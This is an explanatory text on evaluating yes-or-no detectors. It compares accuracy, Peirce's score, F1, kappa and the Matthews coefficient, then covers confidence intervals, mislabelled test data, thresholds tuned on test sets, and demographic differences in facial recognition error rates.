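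The corrected score gives zero to someone who never forecasts a tornado, while accuracy gives 98.2%, so "worthlessness" is too harsh. But readers can't tell from Finley's corrected score of 0.355 that he missed 45% of the tornadoes, or that 72 of his 100 warnings were false.

### Today's scores for Detectors A, B and C

Detectors A, B and C are each 93.5% accurate on the 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show cats. A misses 20 cats and raises 45 false alarms, B misses 60 and raises 5, and C misses none and raises 65.

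| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + specificity) / 2 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Peirce's score | detection rate − false alarm rate | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Matthews coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

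**Balanced accuracy** is the accuracy a detector would have on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives if its two error rates stayed the same. Peirce's score is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two always rank detectors in the same order. Doctors call Peirce's score Youden's index, after a 1950 paper. Neither score changes with prevalence if the error rates stay the same, but neither shows which error rate is worse. For example, a detector that finds 95% of cats and flags 20% of the other pictures has the same Peirce's score as Detector A, 0.75.

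**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. When positives are common, it is the only score in the table that is high for a detector that flags everything.

**Kappa** compares a detector with a random rule that flags the same number of pictures. Detector A flags 125 of the 1,000. A random rule that flagged 125 would make 200 mistakes on average, and A makes 65, which is 67.5% fewer. Kappa's weakness is that this comparison changes with the prevalence and the number of pictures the detector flags.

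The **Matthews coefficient** is the ordinary correlation between the detector's answers and the true labels, counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. It ranges from −1 to 1. Its absolute value is the geometric mean of the two differences that Doolittle multiplied, which are Peirce's score and the amount by which an alarm raises the chance of a cat compared with no alarm. Poor precision therefore lowers the coefficient, so it also depends on prevalence.

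Researchers in biometrics and audio often use the **equal error rate** instead. They move the threshold until the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same, and report that rate. This doesn't work for A, B and C, because each has only one threshold. Detector D, the invented program with bell-curve scores, has an equal error rate of 15.9%, and Detector E has 14.6%. These rates are similar, even though E finds almost twice as many cats as D at a false alarm rate of 1%.

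### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

C ranks first and B last on every score in the table. That ranking suits the owner searching for a lost cat but not the gardener with the sprinkler, for whom B does the least harm. None of the formulas includes how much harm each type of error does, but each implies some relative weight for the two.

With 100 cats and 900 other pictures, each miss lowers Peirce's score by 1/100 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/900, so a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. In general, a miss counts as much as (1 − p) / p false alarms, where p is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms.

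The rate for F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient depends on the detector's other results. One way to find it is to set Detector D's threshold to maximise each score in turn on 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show cats.

| Score maximised | Best threshold | Cats found | False alarms | False alarms accepted for one more cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| F1, kappa or Matthews | about 2.5 | 31 | 61 | about 5 |
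| Peirce's score or balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 | 99 |

The last column gives the exchange rate between missed cats and false alarms at the chosen threshold. A developer who switches from accuracy to Peirce's score goes from a detector that finds a tenth of the cats to one whose alarms are wrong 95% of the time. If a user thinks a missed cat is as bad as 20 false alarms, none of these scores will lead to the right threshold.

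In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2021), Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues compared scores on rain forecasts from Yandex's weather service. They applied six thresholds to one model's rain probabilities to make six yes-or-no forecasters. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked two forecasters differently in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy was higher at high thresholds and balanced accuracy was higher at low ones. Any two of F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient ranked them differently in only 3–7% of comparisons.

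The ranking of A, B and C can also change with prevalence. If their error rates stay the same but only 1% of the photographs show cats, the scores become:

| Score at 1% prevalence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce's score | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

B now ranks first on three of the four. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports the general pattern across 9,261 combinations of prevalence, detection rate and specificity. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient fall when positives are very rare or very common, F1 rises with prevalence, and Peirce's score and balanced accuracy don't change. On a balanced test set, kappa equals Peirce's score, and both rank detectors exactly as accuracy does.

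*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) ranked six models on 156 datasets with different prevalences. The rankings changed more under scores that depend more on prevalence, and least under the AUC. Consistent rankings help when comparing results from different test sets, but the best model can change with prevalence. When a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, C is the best of the three cat-finders at 10% prevalence and B is the best at 1%, so a score that ranks them in the same order each time must be wrong at one or both prevalences.

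### The argument over the Matthews coefficient

The Matthews coefficient has the most determined advocates. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), Chicco and Jurman recommended it over F1 and accuracy, which they said can give inflated results on imbalanced data. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argued that it should become the standard measure for two-class problems.

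In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) compare scores by how many of four rates are guaranteed to be high when the score is high. The rates are the detection rate, the specificity, the precision, and the share of "no" answers that are correct. A high accuracy or F1 guarantees two of the four, a high Peirce's score guarantees three, and only a high Matthews coefficient guarantees all four.

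One of their examples is a test given to 100,001 people, of whom 101 are ill. It detects 100 of the ill people and wrongly flags 5,000 of the healthy ones. Peirce's score is 0.94, which sounds excellent, although only 2% of the people the test flags are ill. The Matthews coefficient of 0.14 is a better warning for a doctor about to treat everyone who tests positive. But Chicco and colleagues add that 0.14 does not mean the test is close to guesswork. A positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before, and a negative result almost rules it out, so the test could still be useful for deciding who needs further examination.

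They also concede two points that the paper's title makes easy to miss: any single score loses information, and the coefficient shouldn't be used to compare results from different datasets. In their example, one study reports a detection rate and specificity of 70% on a balanced test set, and another reports 80% for both on a set with 5% positives. The second classifier is better on both rates, but its Matthews coefficient is 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the first. They recommend Peirce's score for such comparisons.

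Their test on real data illustrates the loss. They trained four programs to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in tissue from 62 people. The Matthews coefficients were all between 0.41 and 0.45, while the detection rates ranged from 73% to 89% and the specificities from 50% to 70%. The program with the lowest Matthews coefficient had the highest Peirce's score. With so few people, those small differences in score may be due to chance, but a hospital would want to know how the rates differ.

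*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also calls the coefficient more informative than accuracy or F1 when one class is rare. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) favours it for severe imbalance and suggests balanced accuracy or kappa for milder cases. Guesné and colleagues, however, warn that the coefficient may understate a model's performance when positives are very rare or very common.

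Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that the guarantee holds only if the reference labels are correct. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier is no better than a coin toss, and 30% of the labels are wrong, all for cases the classifier also gets wrong. If the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, the classifier and the labels agree on 80% of cases, and the Matthews coefficient is 0.6 when it should be 0.

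The simulation is a good warning but a weak argument for any rival score, because Peirce's score also rises to 0.6. A real coin also wouldn't make the same mistakes as the labels. Something has to link the two sets of mistakes, as could happen if annotators saw the program's answers before giving their own.

On a fair reading of the dispute, the Matthews coefficient summarises a detector's results at one prevalence, that of the test set. It is a reasonable choice when that prevalence matches the one in actual use and the user cares about precision, but in many test sets the prevalence doesn't match.

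### Ebert and Milne's case for Peirce's score

Ebert and Milne, by contrast, set three requirements for a measure of skill in forecasting rare disasters and argue that, of the scores in the forecasting literature, only Peirce's meets them all.

The score must first correct for chance, so that random guessing always gets the same value, which rules out F1.

The score must also judge forecasts against the weather. Ebert and Milne explain this with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine instead, the shopper made a mistake in what he bought and the detective made one in what he wrote. Forecasters are like the detective, so their score should measure the share of what happened that they predicted. Precision starts from the forecasts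 and measures the share that came true. On this argument, any score with precision built in is unsuitable, including F1, Doolittle's score and therefore the Matthews coefficient.

Finally, the score must count a miss as worse than a false alarm. One comparison uses two sets of 511 forecasts, each with 98.8% accuracy.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Kappa | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
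| **First set** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| **Second set** | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Kappa stays the same when misses and false alarms change places, while Peirce's score is much higher for the forecaster who missed less.

The choice of score affects actual warnings. One method of avalanche forecasting looks up the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. On Swiss data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 2 and kappa at k = 3. On Scottish data, Peirce's score is highest at k = 3 and kappa at k = 5. Never predicting an avalanche would give the highest accuracy on the Swiss data, because at least 70% of the avalanche predictions there were wrong at every k.

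The requirement about direction makes sense for judging a forecaster's skill, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore precision altogether, as Ebert and Milne do. People who keep closing a road for avalanches that never come may stop taking warnings seriously. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that excessive warnings can damage trust, but treat this as a separate question.

The extra weight on misses comes from how rare the event is, not from how much damage it does. With Finley's data, Peirce's score counts one missed tornado as heavily as 54 false warnings. If tornadoes had been half as common, the figure would have been about 109, even with the same damage per tornado. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would become a drawback for disasters that are severe but common.

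Other scores can be perfect for an imperfect detector. Stephenson proposed one based on the odds ratio, which is TP × TN / (FP × FN). Ebert and Milne object that this score reaches its maximum whenever FP or FN is zero. Detector C misses no cats, so it would get the maximum score despite its 65 false alarms.

### The equal error rate and the threshold in use

To find the equal error rate, an evaluator has to choose the threshold using the test labels. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), whose *AUDDT* toolkit tests detectors of faked audio on 31 datasets, argue that this makes detectors look better than they will be in practice. A company that installs a detector uses one threshold for every kind of recording, whereas calculating the equal error rate separately for each dataset sets a different threshold each time. They therefore report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is 0.5 unless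 the user changes it.

When the toolkit was tried on a widely used speech detector, the detector's accuracy at the fixed threshold was 96% on one set of fakes made with diffusion models and 42% on another set made with similar methods. Its accuracy was 8.7% on a set of genuine recordings played back through a loudspeaker, most of which it labeled as fake. This last set contains no fakes, so a miss rate and an equal error rate can't be computed for it.

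Zhu and colleagues are right about the threshold, but accuracy still depends on the mix of real and fake clips. On EnvSDD, a collection of environmental sounds, the same detector flagged 25.6% of the fakes and 18.0% of the real sounds, which is slightly better than guessing and gives a Peirce's score of 0.08. Its accuracy was only 32.7%, far below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, because about seven-eighths of the clips were fake and the detector seldom flagged anything. Calling every clip fake would have given an accuracy of about 87%. The toolkit also calculates the detection rate and specificity at the fixed threshold, and those two figures describe the detector better than either the accuracy or the equal error rate of 42.7%.

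### Three properties that no score can combine

Since every score so far has some fault, it is natural to ask whether a better formula is waiting to be found. Gösgens and colleagues listed properties that a good score might have and proved that, for two classes, no score can have these three together:

- **Monotonicity**: correcting a mistake always improves the score.
- **Constant baseline**: random guessing gets the same average score, however many cases the guesser flags.
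- **Distance**: the score can be turned into a distance between two sets of labels. A distance is the same in both directions, and going from one set to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. This is useful when the reference labels are only approximately right, because a detector that is close to labels that are close to the truth must itself be fairly close to the truth.

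For the proof, suppose there are four photographs and only photograph 1 shows a cat. Let x be the distance from the truth to an answer that flags only one photograph, a wrong one such as photograph 2. Let y be the distance from the truth to an answer that flags photograph 1 and one wrong photograph, and let z be the distance from the truth to an answer that flags two wrong photographs.

Someone who flags one photograph at random is right a quarter of the time, so the average distance is 3x/4. Someone who flags two at random includes photograph 1 half the time, so the average distance is (y + z)/2. If the baseline is constant, these averages are equal, so 3x = 2y + 2z.

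One route from "only photograph 1" to "only photograph 2" goes through "photographs 1 and 2". Each step has length y, so the direct distance x is at most 2y. Substituting this into the equation gives 3x ≥ x + 2z, so x ≥ z. But flagging photographs 2 and 3 is one mistake worse than flagging only 2, so monotonicity requires z > x, a contradiction.

| Score (two classes) | Monotonicity | Constant baseline | Distance |
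|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 | Yes | No | No |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kappa | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matthews coefficient | Yes | Yes | No |

Gösgens and colleagues think giving up monotonicity would be highly undesirable. They recommend the Matthews coefficient or one of its relatives for users who can do without a distance. The angle whose cosine is the Matthews coefficient is a distance and has an almost constant baseline, so users who need a distance can use that.

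With more than two classes, even monotonicity can fail. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives an example in which adding mistakes raises the Matthews coefficient from 0 to 0.07 and kappa from 0 to 0.02. Gösgens and colleagues therefore suggest using "symmetric balanced accuracy" for such tasks. It averages each class's detection rate and precision, and keeps both monotonicity and the constant baseline.

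Many people who evaluate detectors don't need a distance, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The more serious problem is that none of the properties accounts for how much harm each type of error does. A score could have every listed property except distance and still rank the gardener's three cat-finders in the wrong order, as the Matthews coefficient does.

### What the scores are good for

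These scores are good at exposing detectors that hardly use their input. For a detector that always gives the same answer, Peirce's score and kappa are zero, and balanced accuracy is 0.5. The Matthews formula divides zero by zero in that case, and evaluators usually count the result as zero. In VendorBench-100, where 79 of the 100 images were fake, Peirce's score would have given a different impression than the accuracies did.

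| System | Accuracy | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 0.84 |
| dima806 | 81% | 0.10 |
| **Always fake** | 79% | 0 |
| yaya_source | 73% | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71% | −0.10 |
| TruthScan | 49% | 0.35 |
| haywoodsloan_deploy | 41% | 0.04 |
| DeCLIP | 21% | 0 |

The detectors yaya_source and haywoodsloan_deploy have very different accuracies, but both have a Peirce's score close to zero. TruthScan is well below the constant answer on accuracy and well above it on Peirce's score. In the Swedish mammography trial, accuracy could not separate AI-supported reading from standard double reading, but Peirce's score is 0.79 for AI-supported reading and 0.72 for standard double reading.

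The scores also help with screening. Someone with 36 systems to examine can use Peirce's score to discard those that perform close to chance, then compare the two error rates of the rest.

For one task, Peirce's score alone is almost exactly what an evaluator needs. AI companies often use one model as a "judge" to count how often other models break a rule. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, or equivalently the highest Peirce's score. The reason lies in the share of answers that a judge flags:

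share flagged = false alarm rate + Peirce's score × true share of violations.

When an evaluator subtracts one model's flagged share from another's, the false alarm rate cancels out. Suppose two models break the rule in 4% and 10% of their answers, and the judge has Detector A's error rates. It will flag 8% and 12.5%, so the measured gap is 4.5 points, which is the true gap of 6 points multiplied by the judge's Peirce's score of 0.75. A judge with a higher score would shrink the gap less. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. The flagged shares are still wrong as estimates of how often each model breaks the rule, and correcting them requires the false alarm rate as well as Peirce's score.

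## How well a test set measures each rate

Detector A found 80 of the 100 cats in its test set and wrongly flagged 45 of the other 900 photographs. On another 1,000 photographs of the same kind, it might find 74 cats, or 86. Its 80% and 5% are estimates of its rates on a very large number of such photographs, and estimates like these vary widely in precision.

### Each rate has its own sample size

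The detection rate is estimated from only the 100 pictures with cats, while the false alarm rate is estimated from the 900 without. Adding 9,000 pictures without cats would make the estimate of the false alarm rate much more precise, but the detection rate would be as uncertain as before.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce one that contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. Wilson's method, a common choice for proportions, includes every true rate t that is close enough to the measured rate r:

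|r − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t) / n),

where n is the number of cases in that class. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. Solving for t gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For the detection rate, r is 0.8 and n is 100, so the ends are (0.8192 ± 0.0807) / 1.0384, or 71% and 87%.

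| Detector A | Count | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| False alarm rate | 45 of 900 | 5% | 3.8–6.6% |
| Accuracy | 935 of 1,000 | 93.5% | 91.8–94.9% |

The interval for accuracy is only three points wide, because most of the cases used to calculate it are pictures without cats. Readers who saw only that interval would not know that the detector might miss anywhere from 13% to 29% of cats. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, and measuring this detection rate to within two points either way would take about 1,500 cats.

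Even a large test set can contain few positives. The final test set of the ISIC skin cancer competition had 370,704 images but only 342 cancers. If we treat the images as independent, a measured detection rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 84%, while the matching false alarm rate of 3.7% is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points.

### What a test without errors proves

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some later. If its true false alarm rate is f, the chance that it passes n independent negatives without an alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of f at which this chance is only 5%:

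(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the limit is about 3/n.

The commercial detector TruthScan raised no false alarms on the 21 real images that Deshmukh and colleagues used, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. (With so few images, 3/n gives a slightly high estimate of 14%.) Showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. The same rule applies to misses. Detector C found all 100 cats, but its miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

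PhotoDNA is estimated to produce at most one false positive in 50 billion. Testing that estimate would take 150 billion harmless pictures, about 16 times as many items as Microsoft scanned in 2024, so it presumably comes from a calculation rather than a direct count.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent, and often they are not. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested a face recognition program from the company Idemia by searching for people in a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs. At a suitable threshold, the program returned no false matches in the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Dividing 3 by 3,914 gives an upper limit of 0.08%. But those searches used photographs of only 401 people, and someone who resembles a person in the database in one photograph probably does in others. If every photograph of a person gave the same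 result, the test would contain only 401 independent cases and the limit would be 0.75%. The right limit is somewhere between 0.08% and 0.75%.

False alerts can cluster in a few people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, three of the volunteers set off all seven false alerts. The averages for each group imply that one woman set off five of them. The laboratory calculated a rate for each person before averaging, so its standard errors reflect the number of people rather than the number of walks.

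Those seven alerts give a false alarm rate of 0.17% with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. The laboratory divided this by 100 to predict a rate of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. The division is reasonable because a face has fewer chances to match a stranger on a shorter list. But the evidence for the predicted rate is only three people, though a reader might assume it came from a huge test.

The same reasoning makes Idemia's perfect result less reassuring for large databases. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a companion test, British police can search about 19 million custody images, roughly 100 times as many as the experiment used. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of images, a limit of 0.08% per search becomes about 8%.

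### Wrong labels

Evaluators count a false alarm whenever a detector flags a case labelled negative, so they count a correct alarm as an error if the label is wrong. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pictures labelled "real" are AI-generated. A perfect detector would flag those 50, and the evaluator would report a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

In general, if a share e of the pictures labelled negative are really positive,

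measured false alarm rate = (1 − e) × true false alarm rate + e × detection rate.

The expected measured rate is at least e × detection rate, however good the detector is. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of real pictures, but the first finds 90% of generated pictures and the second finds 40%, their measured rates on this collection would be 0.55% and 0.30%. The first detector would appear to raise almost twice as many false alarms, even though it is the better one.

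Wrong labels are a particular danger in images from the web. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected 1,035,208 images whose metadata named a smartphone. Their filters flagged 99,809 of these (9.6%) as probably not photographs, including illustrations, logos, maps and screenshots. Most of the flagged images may not be AI-generated, but they don't belong in a test of how often detectors flag phone photographs. The filters don't catch everything, and von Stryk and Keuper call their "real" label a heuristic rather than certified truth.

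For *SSAFE* (2026), researchers removed AI-generated images from a set of web photographs by hand. Their best detector flagged 1.7% of the images labelled real in the finished test set, but some of those may have been AI-generated images that the researchers missed. Such images can be hard to recognise, and two annotators had mistaken every generated picture in the Chameleon collection for a real one.

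Checking only the pictures a detector flags takes much less work than checking every label. In the invented collection, the detector that finds 90% of generated pictures would flag about 55 of the 10,000, and tracing their origins would show that only about ten were false alarms. The evaluator should discard the other 45, which were generated but mislabelled "real", instead of adding them to the positives. Adding them would inflate the detection rate, because the detector found all 45, while the five it missed would still be labelled "real".

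### Thresholds chosen on the test data

If an evaluator tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best one, its result is partly due to luck, because the threshold was chosen to fit the chance features of that sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect for a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a whole population, in which a cutoff of 8 points gave the highest Peirce's score, with a detection rate of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

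They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, chose the best cutoff in each sample, and compared the results with the population's rates.

| People in each sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | Average error in detection rate | Average error in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | +6.4 points | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | +1.8 points | −0.6 |

When the cutoff was fixed at 8 in advance, the average errors were less than one point at every sample size. The detection rate was affected more, partly because only 10% of the people had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten of them. The median real study in the pool had only 194 participants and 28 cases.

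Idemia's perfect score also depends on a threshold chosen after the test. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so the National Physical Laboratory suggested a threshold in the gap, such as 3,500. The wide gap is good evidence that the program separates such photographs well. But with new people or worse pictures, some scores could fall on the wrong side of 3,500, and only a second test at that threshold would show how many.

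Developers can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on separate data, as *ArtifactBench* and *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) did. The threshold still depends on the pictures used to set it, however. Von Stryk and Keuper set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate, once on pictures from an older generator and once on a recent mixture of real and AI-generated images. They then applied both thresholds to the same 9,115 phone photographs.

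| Detector | False alarm rate, threshold set on older pictures | False alarm rate, threshold set on recent pictures |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| RIGID | 97.9% | 58.2% |

The 95% intervals for UnivFD's false positive rate are 0.1–0.3% at one threshold and 38.0–40.1% at the other. Both are narrow because there are thousands of photographs, but they account only for chance in which photographs were sampled, and the choice of threshold affects the rate far more. The 0.2% rate doesn't show that UnivFD is a good detector, because at that threshold it detects almost none of the recent AI-generated images. Testing on the phone photographs alone could not reveal this, since none of them are AI-generated.

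Even a threshold set on real photographs alone may not keep its intended false alarm rate. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes thresholds set so that 5% of the real images in a reference set exceed them. With one version of the detector, such a threshold flagged 4.1% of real images across 24 evaluation sets but 7.6% in the group collected "in the wild".

### Rates that do not match the decision rule

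A published rate can be wrong even when the labels and threshold are fine. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (November 2026), Xiao recomputed the error rates of a public program that flags suspiciously similar texts. One version had a reported false alarm rate of 0.500036 at a threshold of 0.5, but Xiao counted 23 false alarms among 1,500 negatives, a rate of 0.015.

The original code estimated the false alarm rate by drawing a straight line between the rates at the nearest thresholds on the ROC curve, instead of applying the threshold to the cases. The classifier was a decision stump, which makes a single split and so can give only two different scores. Suppose they are 0.01 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.99, the stump flags 1.5% of negatives, and with a threshold of 0.01 it flags all of them. The straight line gives a false alarm rate of about 51% at a threshold of 0.5. But no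 case scores between 0.01 and 0.99, so the actual rate at 0.5 is still 1.5%.

Xiao found that this shortcut had produced the reported rates for all 21 versions of the program. Counting directly changed the false alarm rate for 19 of them. A reader could have spotted the error, because 0.500036 of 1,500 cases is 750.054, and a detector can't flag a fraction of a case.

Readers can also be misled by combining rates measured at different thresholds. *FRTE Demographics*, from the American standards institute NIST, reports both error rates for many face recognition programs. It measures false matches at a threshold that produces 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, and misses at a stricter threshold that produces 1 false match per 100,000. Each rate is useful for comparing programs, but the two together do not describe any program at a single threshold.

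### Each rate is an average over kinds of image

The false alarm rate is an average of the rates for each group of negatives, weighted by the group's share of the negatives in the test set. The detection rate is a similar average over the positives, and Gushchin and colleagues report it separately for each image generator. Both rates therefore depend on which kinds of cases the evaluator collected.

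*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, drew wide attention to such differences. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019, NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested also performed differently across demographic groups.

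The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives both rates by group for a Cognitec program that British police were then using to search custody photographs. The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers and a database with equal numbers of pictures from each of the six groups below. A detection means the program returned the right person, and a false alarm means it returned somebody when the person searched for was not in the database. The figures are for a threshold of 0.8.

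| Group | Volunteers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| **All volunteers** | 401 | 99.0% | 2.7% |

(The total includes 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity.)

The detection rates are almost equal, so a police force that looked only at them would see no problem. The overall false alarm rate of 2.7% greatly understates the rate for Black women and greatly overstates it for white people. The figure for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the true rate roughly between 5% and 15%. That range is wide, but it is still well above the rates for Black men and white people.

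In this kind of search, a false alarm mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the program returns, and who could become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The Home Office's *Summary* says that a trained operator and an investigator must each check a match by eye, and that the Home Office has bought a new algorithm.

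The same program would have a different overall false alarm rate if it were tested on a different mix of people. If the search photographs had the same demographic mix as the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, most would show white men, and the overall rate would be about 0.6%. The rate for Black women would still be 9.9%, but they would account for only about 1% of the searches.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false alarms in the test, but lowered the detection rate to 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. The groups differed mainly in false alarms at 0.8 and only in misses at 0.9, so reporting one rate at one threshold would have shown only part of the pattern.

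The two errors can also have different causes. NIST explains that misses depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when, for example, dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches vary between groups even in excellent portraits, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from certain groups, possibly because those groups were rare in the training data. Better lighting would therefore help reduce misses but probably do little about false matches.

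Splitting a test set into groups leaves fewer cases in each. In the test of Corsight's live system, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 55 was 0.83% for Black women and zero for white volunteers. This difference was based on only seven alerts and was not statistically significant, and the National Physical Laboratory classed the system as equitable at that threshold. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 alerts, and the differences between groups were significant. The result at 55 is therefore weak evidence that the system treats the groups equally. If there is a real difference at 55, failing to detect it was a Type II error.

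Comparing many groups increases the risk of a Type I error, which here means finding a difference that does not exist. If an evaluator makes 12 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is 46%. The laboratory notes that stricter tests would reduce this risk but would also miss more real differences.

A detector's error rates can vary with the conditions in which images are captured, as well as between groups of people. Corsight's detection rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups, although the mix of volunteers also changed from day to day. In von Stryk and Keuper's tests on phone photographs, the false alarm rates of 10 of the 12 detectors each varied by less than eight percentage points with scene brightness, but AIDE's was 24.6 points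 higher in very low light.

A test set can also leave out a group almost entirely. Modern phones process photographs heavily, which might make the photographs look artificial to a detector. The full LAION-Mobile collection has 675,816 photographs for which the phone's release year is known, but only 212 of them came from phones released in 2021 or later. The overall false alarm rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often detectors would flag photographs from the phones people buy today.
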